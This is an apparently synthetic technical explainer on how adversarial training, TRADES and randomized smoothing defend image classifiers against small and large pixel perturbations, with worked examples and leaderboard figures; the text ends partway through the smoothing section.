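# Adversarial Training, Randomized Smoothing and Input Transformations Against Large Image Perturbations

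## Perturbations, budgets and the two kinds of large-budget attack

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial attack deliberately alters the picture's pixels to make the classifier err. In the familiar version, the label changes even though the alteration is too faint for a person to notice. In a newer version, the attacker alters the picture until nobody could recognize what is in it, but the classifier still returns the original label. In both cases, the perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, and the budget is the limit on the perturbation's size.

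Researchers have developed three well-known families of defence against the faint kind of attack. Adversarial training generates attacked images while the model is learning and trains it to label them correctly. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the label the classifier gives most often. Input transformations use JPEG compression, blurring, or random resizing and padding to try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested all three against the second kind of attack, which they were not designed for.

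### Images, losses and gradients

The usual notation follows *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). A grey image of $h$ by $w$ pixels is a list of $hw$ numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, so budgets are often written as fractions of 255.

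A classifier $f$ turns this list, $x$, into one probability per class. The probabilities sum to one, and the label is the class with the largest. A small change to the image can alter these probabilities without changing the label, so an attacker needs a finer measure than the label and uses the loss $J(x, y)$. This is usually the cross-entropy, which for a correct label $y$ is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $y$. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

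The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x J$, is another list of 3,072 numbers. Each is a slope: how fast the loss rises if that one pixel value goes up a little. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes slopes for the weights during training, computes these cheaply too. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a one-step attack built on them, the fast gradient sign method:

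$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)).$$

Every pixel value moves by the same amount $\epsilon$, up where the slope of the loss is positive and down where it is negative. If $g_i$ is the slope for pixel value $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the change to that value, then close to $x$ the loss rises by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. When no change may exceed $\epsilon$, this sum is largest if each value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its slope, which is why the attack uses only the sign. The loss then rises by about $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Each term is tiny, but there are 3,072 of them and they all increase the loss.

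### Two distances and how to convert them

Two measures of size dominate this literature. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one pixel value. The L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes:

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|, \qquad \lVert x'-x\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}.$$

An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value in the image by up to eight levels out of 255. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean norm of the whole perturbation, so the attacker can make small changes across the image or larger ones in a single corner.

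If none of an image's $d$ numbers changes by more than $\epsilon$, the squared changes sum to at most $d\epsilon^2$, so the L2 distance is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 numbers, so a budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of at most $(8/255)\sqrt{3072}$, or about 1.74. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) and *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) both use this conversion because randomized smoothing typically gives its guarantees in L2. A guarantee out to an L2 distance of 1.74 covers every perturbation within 8/255. However, a perturbation within that L2 distance can still exceed the 8/255 limit. For example, changing three numbers from 0 to 1 gives an L2 distance of about 1.73, but each change is about 32 times the limit.

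The largest L2 distance that Borji used on CIFAR-10 was roughly 16. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes every pixel value by 16/55.4, or 0.29 of the full range, which is about 74 levels out of 255. Spreading it evenly keeps the largest single change as small as possible, so any perturbation with an L2 distance of 16 changes at least one pixel value by 0.29 or more. That is about nine times the 8/255 budget, so no perturbation of that L2 size fits within it.

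An L2 distance means little without the size of the image. Researchers often feed ImageNet photographs to classifiers at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. An L2 distance of 16, spread evenly over those numbers, changes each by about 0.04 of its range, or roughly ten of its 256 levels.

Neither distance tracks what a person sees, and Carlini and Wagner say that no metric does so perfectly. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph, both at the same L2 distance of 19 from the original. In one, a pineapple has replaced the bird. In the other, random noise covers the photograph, but the bird is still there.

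### Projected gradient descent

The one-step attack relies on the loss being close to a straight line, which becomes a poor approximation as the budget grows. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard label-changing attack. Under an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$ it goes like this:

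1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the correct label at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its slope's sign.
4. Project: return any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original to the nearest value allowed, and keep everything between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

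In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t, y))\big).$$

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, with 7 steps in training and 20 in their hardest test. A pixel value that is originally 100 can therefore range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the slope stays positive, it moves to 105, 107 and then 109, and the projection returns it to 108. With an L2 budget, the step usually follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation until its L2 length fits the budget.

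PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, but a higher one might exist elsewhere within the budget. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, so the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence for ordinary networks, but it assumes that gradients help the attack find inputs with higher loss, and some defences break that assumption.

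### What the attacker knows, and how to score a defence

A claim that a model "resists attack" is meaningful only if it specifies the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. The budget is part of the attacker's capabilities. Evaluations conventionally assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's weights and its defence. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design is public. A randomized defence may still keep each fresh random draw secret, provided the attacker knows the distribution it comes from.

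An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using what the attacker knows about it. Off-the-shelf attacks can fail even when a new defence isn't robust, for instance because the defence makes the gradient useless without removing the harmful perturbations. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the defences' designers had tried to evaluate them adaptively. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

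Defenses are usually scored by robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of defended models, defines this as the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under *every* perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is generally intractable, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a stronger attack could fool the classifier on more images. For example, one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

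RobustBench fixes the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the 98 models in the catalogue average 53.44% robust accuracy at 8/255, and that the best reaches 75.28%. Even the best model therefore fails on about a quarter of the images, although people barely notice perturbations of this size.

These figures cover only part of the field, because Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that have zero gradients or behave randomly, which no standard attack evaluates reliably. JPEG compression rounds values, so its gradients are zero almost everywhere, and randomized smoothing and random resizing both depend on chance. The leaderboard therefore omits much of two of the three defence families, randomized smoothing and input transformations, and evidence about them has to come from attacks designed for each defence.

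### Two problems with opposite constraints

Borji (2022), in an earlier paper also called *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, set the two kinds of attack next to each other as mirror images, and Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, wrote both as optimisation problems. With $\epsilon$ for the maximum distance and $m$ for the minimum:

| | Label-changing attack | Label-keeping attack |
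|---|---|---|
| Distance from the original | $\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \epsilon$ | $\lVert x'-x\rVert \ge m$ |
| Model's answer | $f(x') \ne y$ | $f(x') = y$ |
| What the attacker does to the loss $J(x', y)$ | maximises it | minimises it |
| What people see | still $y$ | no longer $y$ |

The two kinds of attack also have different practical consequences. Nie and colleagues compare the first to a missed detection, such as a car's vision system overlooking a vehicle ahead, and the second to a false alarm, such as a face-recognition system accepting a meaningless image as an authorised user.

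The last row matters most, and no algorithm can check it. Borji's original condition referred directly to a human judge, and distance was substituted because nobody can put a person inside an optimisation loop. For the label-changing attack, distance is a good substitute while $\epsilon$ is small, because a change of eight levels does not turn a cat into a dog. It fails at large budgets, because an attacker who may move every value by 0.5 can turn any photograph into a flat grey square.

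The substitute is weaker for the label-keeping attack, because a large distance allows an unrecognisable image but doesn't guarantee one. Adding 0.29 to every pixel value in a dark photograph of a cat produces a brighter photograph of the same cat at an L2 distance of 16. A different cat photograph would probably also meet the distance and label conditions. Any claim about this attack therefore needs separate evidence that people fail to recognise the images, such as Borji's pilot with five participants.

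Robust accuracy cannot detect this failure because it treats the original image's label as the right answer. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption explicitly and justifies it on the grounds that the perturbation is small. If a label-keeping attack is evaluated the same way, a model that confidently labels coloured noise "cat" gets a perfect score.

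A defence against label-changing attacks may succeed and still be irrelevant to label-keeping attacks. It tries to make $f$ constant within distance $\epsilon$ of each image, whereas label-keeping attacks operate beyond distance $m$. When $m$ is much larger than $\epsilon$, the model's behaviour inside the small region does not determine its behaviour outside. An ordinary classifier also cannot reject an image as belonging to none of its classes. Its ten probabilities must sum to one, so it assigns one of the ten labels to every image, including noise, and the attacker only has to find noise that receives the desired label.

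Robustness to one kind of attack does not imply robustness to the other. For example, a classifier that answers "cat" to everything is immune to label-changing attacks on cat pictures at any budget, but label-keeping attacks on them succeed without effort. Conversely, a classifier that reliably rejects noise could still mistake a cat for a dog after a change of eight levels.

The two goals can even conflict. Tramèr and colleagues examined a classifier of handwritten digits with a proof that, for 87% of test images, no perturbation up to an L-infinity distance of 0.4 could change its correct answer. Within that distance, they redrew digits by hand so that people read a different digit, and the model agreed with the people on only 12% of them, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed the original answer even for altered images where that answer had become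 wrong. The result carries over only in part, because their altered digits were still legible, whereas a label-keeping attack in the sense used here leaves nothing to read. It also required a budget large enough to redraw a digit, and 8/255 on a colour photograph is far too small for a comparable change. Defences built for that smaller budget are more likely to be irrelevant than harmful.

None of this contradicts the defences' claims. Carlini and colleagues put large perturbations that change an image's meaning outside the scope of such defences, and they count an attack as a break only under the conditions specified for the defence. For example, a model trained to withstand perturbations of 8/255 is not claimed to withstand noise at an L2 distance of 16.

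## Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to label attacked images correctly, is the most widely studied defence against label-changing attacks. All 186 models in Bunzel's survey of the RobustBench leaderboard were trained this way.

### The objective and the training loop

Mądry and colleagues expressed the aim as one formula. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution that images and labels come from, and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of perturbations $\delta$ that the budget allows. Training then looks for

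$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding, with the weights fixed, the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding weights that make this highest loss low on average. Statisticians have studied such min-max problems since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. A value near zero would amount to a guarantee that no attack within the budget works, because even the worst allowed perturbation would leave the loss low.

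Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD stands in for it. The training loop goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Freeze the weights and run PGD on each image, from a random starting point within the budget.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels, and change the weights slightly to reduce it.
4. Go on to the next batch and attack it using the new weights.

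Step 3 treats the attacked images as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation still gives a direction that lowers the maximum. The theorem doesn't strictly cover these networks, because their loss isn't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless found that the attacked loss fell steadily when they trained this way. Because the maxima are approximate, training doesn't guarantee robustness, and another attack within the same budget may succeed where PGD failed.

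### A linear example

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be computed without a search. For example, suppose a classifier with weights (2, −1) answers "positive" when the weighted sum of an image's two pixel values is above zero. For an image with pixel values (0.6, 0.4) and a true label of positive, the weighted sum, which serves as the margin here, is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the classifier is right.

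An attacker who may change each value by up to $e$ reduces the margin most by lowering the first value, which has a positive weight, and raising the second, which has a negative one. These changes reduce the margin by $2e$ and $e$, leaving $0.8 - 3e$. At $e = 0.1$ the image becomes (0.5, 0.5) and the margin is 0.5, so the answer is still right. At $e = 0.3$ the image becomes (0.3, 0.7) and the margin is −0.1, so the answer is wrong. The answer changes at $e = 0.8/3$, or about 0.27.

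For any weights $w$ and a label $y$ of +1 or −1, the worst margin is

$$y\,(w \cdot x) - e \sum_i |w_i|.$$

So adversarial training of a linear classifier is ordinary training with $e$ subtracted from every margin for each unit of weight. This favours putting the weight on a few informative pixels. With weights (2, 0), the same image has a margin of $1.2 - 2e$, which is still 0.6 at $e = 0.3$. On other images the second pixel might matter, and a classifier that ignores it will misclassify some of them even without an attack.

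### Attack steps and their cost

The trainer has to choose the perturbation budget and the number of attack steps before training. The usual budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, which are also the budgets used in the leaderboard's tests.

Training with a single attack step would take the least computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that it fails at larger perturbation budgets. The one-step attack produces a narrow set of images, and the network overfits to them. The network does badly on clean images and has no resistance to PGD. At small budgets, one step often finds nearly the same images as PGD.

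A pixel value that starts at one end of the permitted range must move 16 levels to reach the other. The seven two-level steps that Mądry and colleagues used cover 14 levels, and the ten steps that later became standard cover 20. Each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. On ImageNet, where the images are much larger, some training runs use fewer steps. The four main networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three-step PGD.

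### The loss of clean accuracy

The wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 classified 95.2% of unattacked images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Newer models have narrowed this gap but not closed it. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found average gaps of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has equally small photographs in 100 classes, the gap was 17.5 points. For about half of the models, Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related architecture, but leaving those models out barely changes the CIFAR-10 figure.

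Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, analyse a toy problem from Tsipras and colleagues that helps explain the loss. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals the label about 90% of the time, and many weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with mean $\alpha$ times the label and standard deviation 1.

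Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.05 and there are 3,000 weak features. Each one is nearly useless alone, but the sign of their average matches the label 99.7% of the time, so an ordinary classifier will rely on them. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can shift every weak feature against the label by that amount. For a positive example, this moves their expected average from 0.05 to −0.05. The classifier's accuracy falls to 0.3%. The same budget cannot change the strong feature from +1 to −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature remains 90% accurate. Adversarial training favours this second classifier, even though its clean accuracy is almost ten points lower.

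The toy problem has the conflict built in. It shows how a trade-off can arise but not how large it must be for photographs, because nobody knows how much of their useful information is in features this fragile. Researchers are still trying to reduce the trade-off. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its method with eleven others on small networks, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) accepts a modest drop in clean accuracy as the usual consequence of its gains in robustness.

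### TRADES

The main variant of adversarial training, TRADES, dates from 2019. Its designers, Zhang and colleagues, separated accuracy on the clean image from stability under attack, so that a trainer can set the balance between them:

$$J(x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes any change in the predicted probabilities. The change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when the probabilities $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as they move apart. The attack in the inner loop searches for the perturbation that changes the prediction most.

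If a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one, the clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With $\beta = 5$, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues used, the total is about 1.24. The original objective, which doesn't use the clean image, would give $-\ln 0.6$, or 0.51. The penalty doesn't contain the label, so only the clean loss increases when a network gives the same wrong answer to both versions of an image.

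Comparing the two methods requires a strong attack, usually AutoAttack. It combines two variants of PGD, a search for the smallest label-changing perturbation, and a random search called Square that needs no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier gets it right under all four. In a comparison by Addepalli and colleagues at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, TRADES had 80.5% clean and 49.4% robust accuracy, against 81.1% and 48.6% for plain PGD training. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite order for robust accuracy, using a much smaller $\beta$ of 0.6 and a similar attack. TRADES had 83.0% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy, against 84.6% and 49.1% for PGD training. Neither method is clearly better on small networks. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), TRADES can produce misleading gradients under some settings, so a test with PGD alone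 may overstate its robustness.

### The best robust accuracies and where they came from

In 2024, Amini and colleagues set the top result on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 75.28%, and the ImageNet record of 62.12% at 4/255. Both still stood in 2026, when Bunzel's survey found no newer model on the leaderboard. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues had reached 59.53% in 2019, according to RobustBench, with the help of extra unlabelled images. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% and Peng and colleagues 71.07% in 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024.

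Most of the rise since 2019 came from more data and larger networks. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images, so researchers generate more with diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures. Wang and colleagues used tens of millions of generated images. The record run by Bartoldson and colleagues processed 500 million samples, including 300 million distinct synthetic images. Another of their networks still reached 71.7% after training only on synthetic images, so real photographs were almost unnecessary.

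To decide how large the network should be, Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of models and fitted a formula to their losses. For ideal synthetic images it has the form

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training samples, $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become, and the other letters are fitted constants. With good synthetic data, the best use of extra computing power is to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate. By this standard, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network for their data. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% and beat their 267-million-weight network by almost a point.

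Changes to the network's design or the loss have made less difference on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues gained 0.4 points by modifying the architecture. A new loss in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) raised a mid-sized network's robust accuracy from 55.19% with TRADES to 55.79%. On ImageNet, by contrast, newer architectures and training recipes must account for most of the progress, because all but one of the 30 leaderboard models used no extra training data. The record holder is a Swin-L, a large transformer network.

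Amini and colleagues made the last gains by modifying the best existing models without further training. They froze the weights and measured the mean and standard deviation of each internal feature channel over the training images. They then inserted an operation that replaces any value close to its channel's mean with the mean itself and leaves larger deviations unchanged. They reasoned that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. This raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28% and the ImageNet record from 59.56% to 62.12%, while clean accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points.

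A flat operation like this one also has a gradient of zero, so the improvement could come partly from hiding the gradient. Amini and colleagues checked for this on a small network, ResNet-18. Under the gradient-free Square attack, the operation raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3%. Under an adaptive attack designed to avoid changes the operation would erase, accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 51.6% for the unmodified network, so most of the gain remained. The record-holding models are much larger, however, and the last point and a half on CIFAR-10 is less certain than the 73.71% it adds to.

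*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher robust accuracy, 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for a randomized network without adversarial training. The paper tests the network with a version of AutoAttack for randomized models, which averages gradients over 20 random draws. RobustBench excludes randomized models, so the figure doesn't belong in the same ranking.

In the fitted formula, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off at about 90% as scale increases, partly because some attacked images no longer show their original class even at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, while their record run needed a little over $10^{21}$.

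### Raising the training budget

If a network trained at 8/255 is weak against larger perturbations, training it on ever larger ones must eventually fail, as the linear example shows. If we add a second training image, (0.2, 0.7), with a negative label, the largest difference between the two images in either coordinate is 0.4. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can therefore turn either of them into (0.4, 0.55).

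Suppose a classifier gives this shared point a probability $p$ of being positive. The worst loss is then at least $-\ln p$ on the positive image and at least $-\ln(1-p)$ on the negative image. The sum of these bounds is smallest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals $2\ln 2$, or about 1.39. A classifier that outputs 0.5 regardless of the input achieves this total, so once the budget reaches 0.2, no classifier of any size can have a lower sum of worst-case losses on this pair.

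Photographs of different classes usually differ so much in at least one pixel value that exact overlap is not the main problem at 16/255. But a network that is too small can collapse at perturbations well below the size that causes overlap, because separating boxes around the images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves. Some of the small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD predicted one fixed class, although the same networks learned well from clean images.

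Larger networks usually get worse without collapsing. Addepalli and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models at perturbation budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 and attacked them at both budgets, using AutoAttack at 8/255 and GAMA, a strong gradient attack, at 16/255. In the table, AWP is a version of TRADES that perturbs the weights as well as the images.

| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
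|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% |
| PGD training | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47% | 49.87% | 19.66% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.55% | 15.92% |

PGD training at the larger budget raises accuracy at 16/255 by 11 points but lowers clean accuracy by 16 points. TRADES does worse on every measure, including accuracy against attacks of the size it was trained on. Shaeiri and colleagues noticed that the training loss stops improving very early at large budgets. They proposed training at 8/255 first and then continuing at 16/255 for only five passes through the data. Another difficulty, according to Addepalli and colleagues, is that some images of frogs begin to look like deer when attacked at 16/255, but are still labeled "frog" during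 training.

Xie, Xiang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Blind Adversarial Training* that using a single perturbation budget for all images leaves a network weak against stronger attacks and needlessly reduces its accuracy on clean images. Their method gives each image its own budget. It finds a small perturbation that just changes the image's label, shortens it if it exceeds the current average length, and multiplies the result by 0.9 so that the attacked image tends to stay on the correct side of the decision boundary.

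Addepalli and colleagues kept the common maximum of 16/255 but changed what the network learns from the largest perturbations. They call the method oracle-aligned adversarial training, the "oracle" being the label that a person would give. The budget starts at 4/255 and grows during training. Up to 12/255, training proceeds much as in AWP. After that, it alternates between two treatments:

- The attack raises the loss but pays a penalty for visible change, measured by how far the image moves in the internal features of a robust network. The network learns to keep its original prediction on the result.
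- The attack runs at a still larger reference budget, and a projection then brings the perturbation back within the current one. The network's target is a mixture of its predictions for the clean image and for the image at the reference budget, so its answer may shift if the picture seems to be turning into something else.

A ResNet-18 trained this way had 80.24% clean accuracy and 50.88% robust accuracy at 8/255, the latter slightly higher than that of any model in the table. Under GAMA at 16/255, its accuracy was 22.73%, compared with 26.73% for plain PGD training at 16/255, which was also about a point better under Square. But the new method recovered 15 points of clean accuracy while keeping much of the resistance to larger perturbations. On a larger network, it improved on AWP from 56.17% to 58.04% at 8/255, and from 30.87% to 35.31% under two gradient-free attacks at 16/255. Training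 took no longer than with AWP, but about two thirds of the images were still misclassified under perturbations of 16/255.

### Images beyond the training budget

The min-max objective depends on the network's output at $x + \delta$ only for perturbations $\delta$ within $\mathcal{S}$, so two networks that agree on every image within the budget have the same score, however much they differ elsewhere. In the linear example, a classifier trained at $e = 0.1$ might remain correct up to 0.27, but only because it is linear, since the objective doesn't require it to be correct beyond 0.1.

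Measurements by Amini and colleagues show what happens just outside the budget. They attacked a ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and an ordinary ResNet-18, using the two PGD variants from AutoAttack:

| Attack budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.36% | 84.59% |
| 1/255 | 49.09% | 81.10% |
| 2/255 | 4.86% | 77.72% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.88% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.12% |
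| 12/255 | not tested | 28.12% |
| 16/255 | not tested | 11.97% |

The adversarially trained network loses about 4.4 points of accuracy per level up to its training budget of 8/255 and about 4.6 points per level beyond it. On handwritten digits, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply soon after the training budget of 0.3. Both networks were trained with the same objective, so the difference is consistent with behaviour outside the budget depending on the data and the network.

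Even a budget of 16/255 allows an L2 distance of at most 3.5 on CIFAR-10, much less than the roughly 16 that Borji's label-keeping attacks reached. The images within 8/255 of a given photograph fill a box with sides of at most 16/255, which in 3,072 dimensions takes up no more than about $10^{-3694}$ of the space of possible images. The boxes around 500 million training samples would together cover at most about $10^{-3685}$ of it. Nearly all of the remaining space looks like noise to a person, and a label-keeping attacker can search it freely.

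Adversarial training does not directly train a network to lower the probability of "cat" as the cat disappears from the picture. It may still change how the network responds to noise, because the same weights process every input, but this would be a side effect that only tests like Borji's can measure.

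## Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, unlike adversarial training, gives a guarantee against stronger attacks. For each image, it gives a certified radius within which no perturbation changes the prediction. The guarantee holds with a stated statistical confidence and applies to networks of any size or design.

### The smoothed classifier

The method starts from an ordinary classifier $f$, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give when random noise covers the image:

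$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ adds an independent Gaussian random number, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, to every pixel value. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has an L2 norm of about 28, far larger than that of any perturbation the method can certify at that noise level.

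The smoothed classifier's votes change gradually between two nearly identical images, even if the base classifier $f$ switches its label between them, because the noisy copies of both images come from nearly the same distribution. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the distributions around two images that are 0.1 apart in L2 distance overlap by 92%. For any $f$, the share of copies labeled "cat" can therefore differ by at most 8 percentage points between the two images.

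Lecuyer and colleagues derived the first robustness guarantee of this kind from differential privacy, a theory about protecting individual records in a database, and Li and colleagues improved it. Both guarantees gave smaller radii than can be proved. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

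### The certificate

Suppose that $f$ labels noisy copies of $x$ "cat" with a probability of at least $p_A$, and gives every other label with a probability of at most $p_B$. Then $g$ answers "cat" for every image within an L2 distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a fraction $p$ of a normal distribution below it. It is 0 for $p = 0.5$ and 2.33 for $p = 0.99$. If we know only that the other labels' probabilities sum to at most $1 - p_A$, the formula reduces to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

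The proof works by finding the worst base classifier that fits the known vote share. Suppose $f$ labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat", and an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, which shifts the whole cloud of copies by $\delta$. The "cat" share falls most if the other 1% consists of the points whose probability rises most under the shift, which are those farthest out in the direction of $\delta$. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, with "cat" on the near side and another label on the far side. Cohen and colleagues prove this with an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.

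Along the direction of $\delta$, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional bell curve, and the flat boundary lies $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ away from $x$. After the move, the share of "cat" is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A perturbation of length 0.5 leaves "cat" with at least 91% of the votes and one of length 1.0 leaves it with at least 63%. At 1.16 the guaranteed share reaches 50%.

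No method can certify a radius larger than $R$ from the vote shares alone, because a classifier with a flat boundary can produce the same vote shares and change its answer just beyond $R$. A real network's boundary is usually more favourable, so its answer may stay the same under larger perturbations, but the vote shares are not enough to prove this.

### The sampling procedure

Nobody can compute the vote probabilities of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Their procedure for certifying an image goes like this:

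1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound $p_A$ on the label's true probability that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p_A$ is above one half, return the label and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Otherwise abstain.

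Step 2 uses fresh copies because the label that won the first draw probably won partly by luck, so reusing that draw would overstate its share. If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "cat", the lower bound is about 0.990, which gives the radius of 1.16 at $\sigma = 0.5$. If only 50,400 are, the bound falls just below one half and the procedure abstains, even though most copies were classified as "cat". The chance of returning a radius that is too large is at most 0.1% per image.

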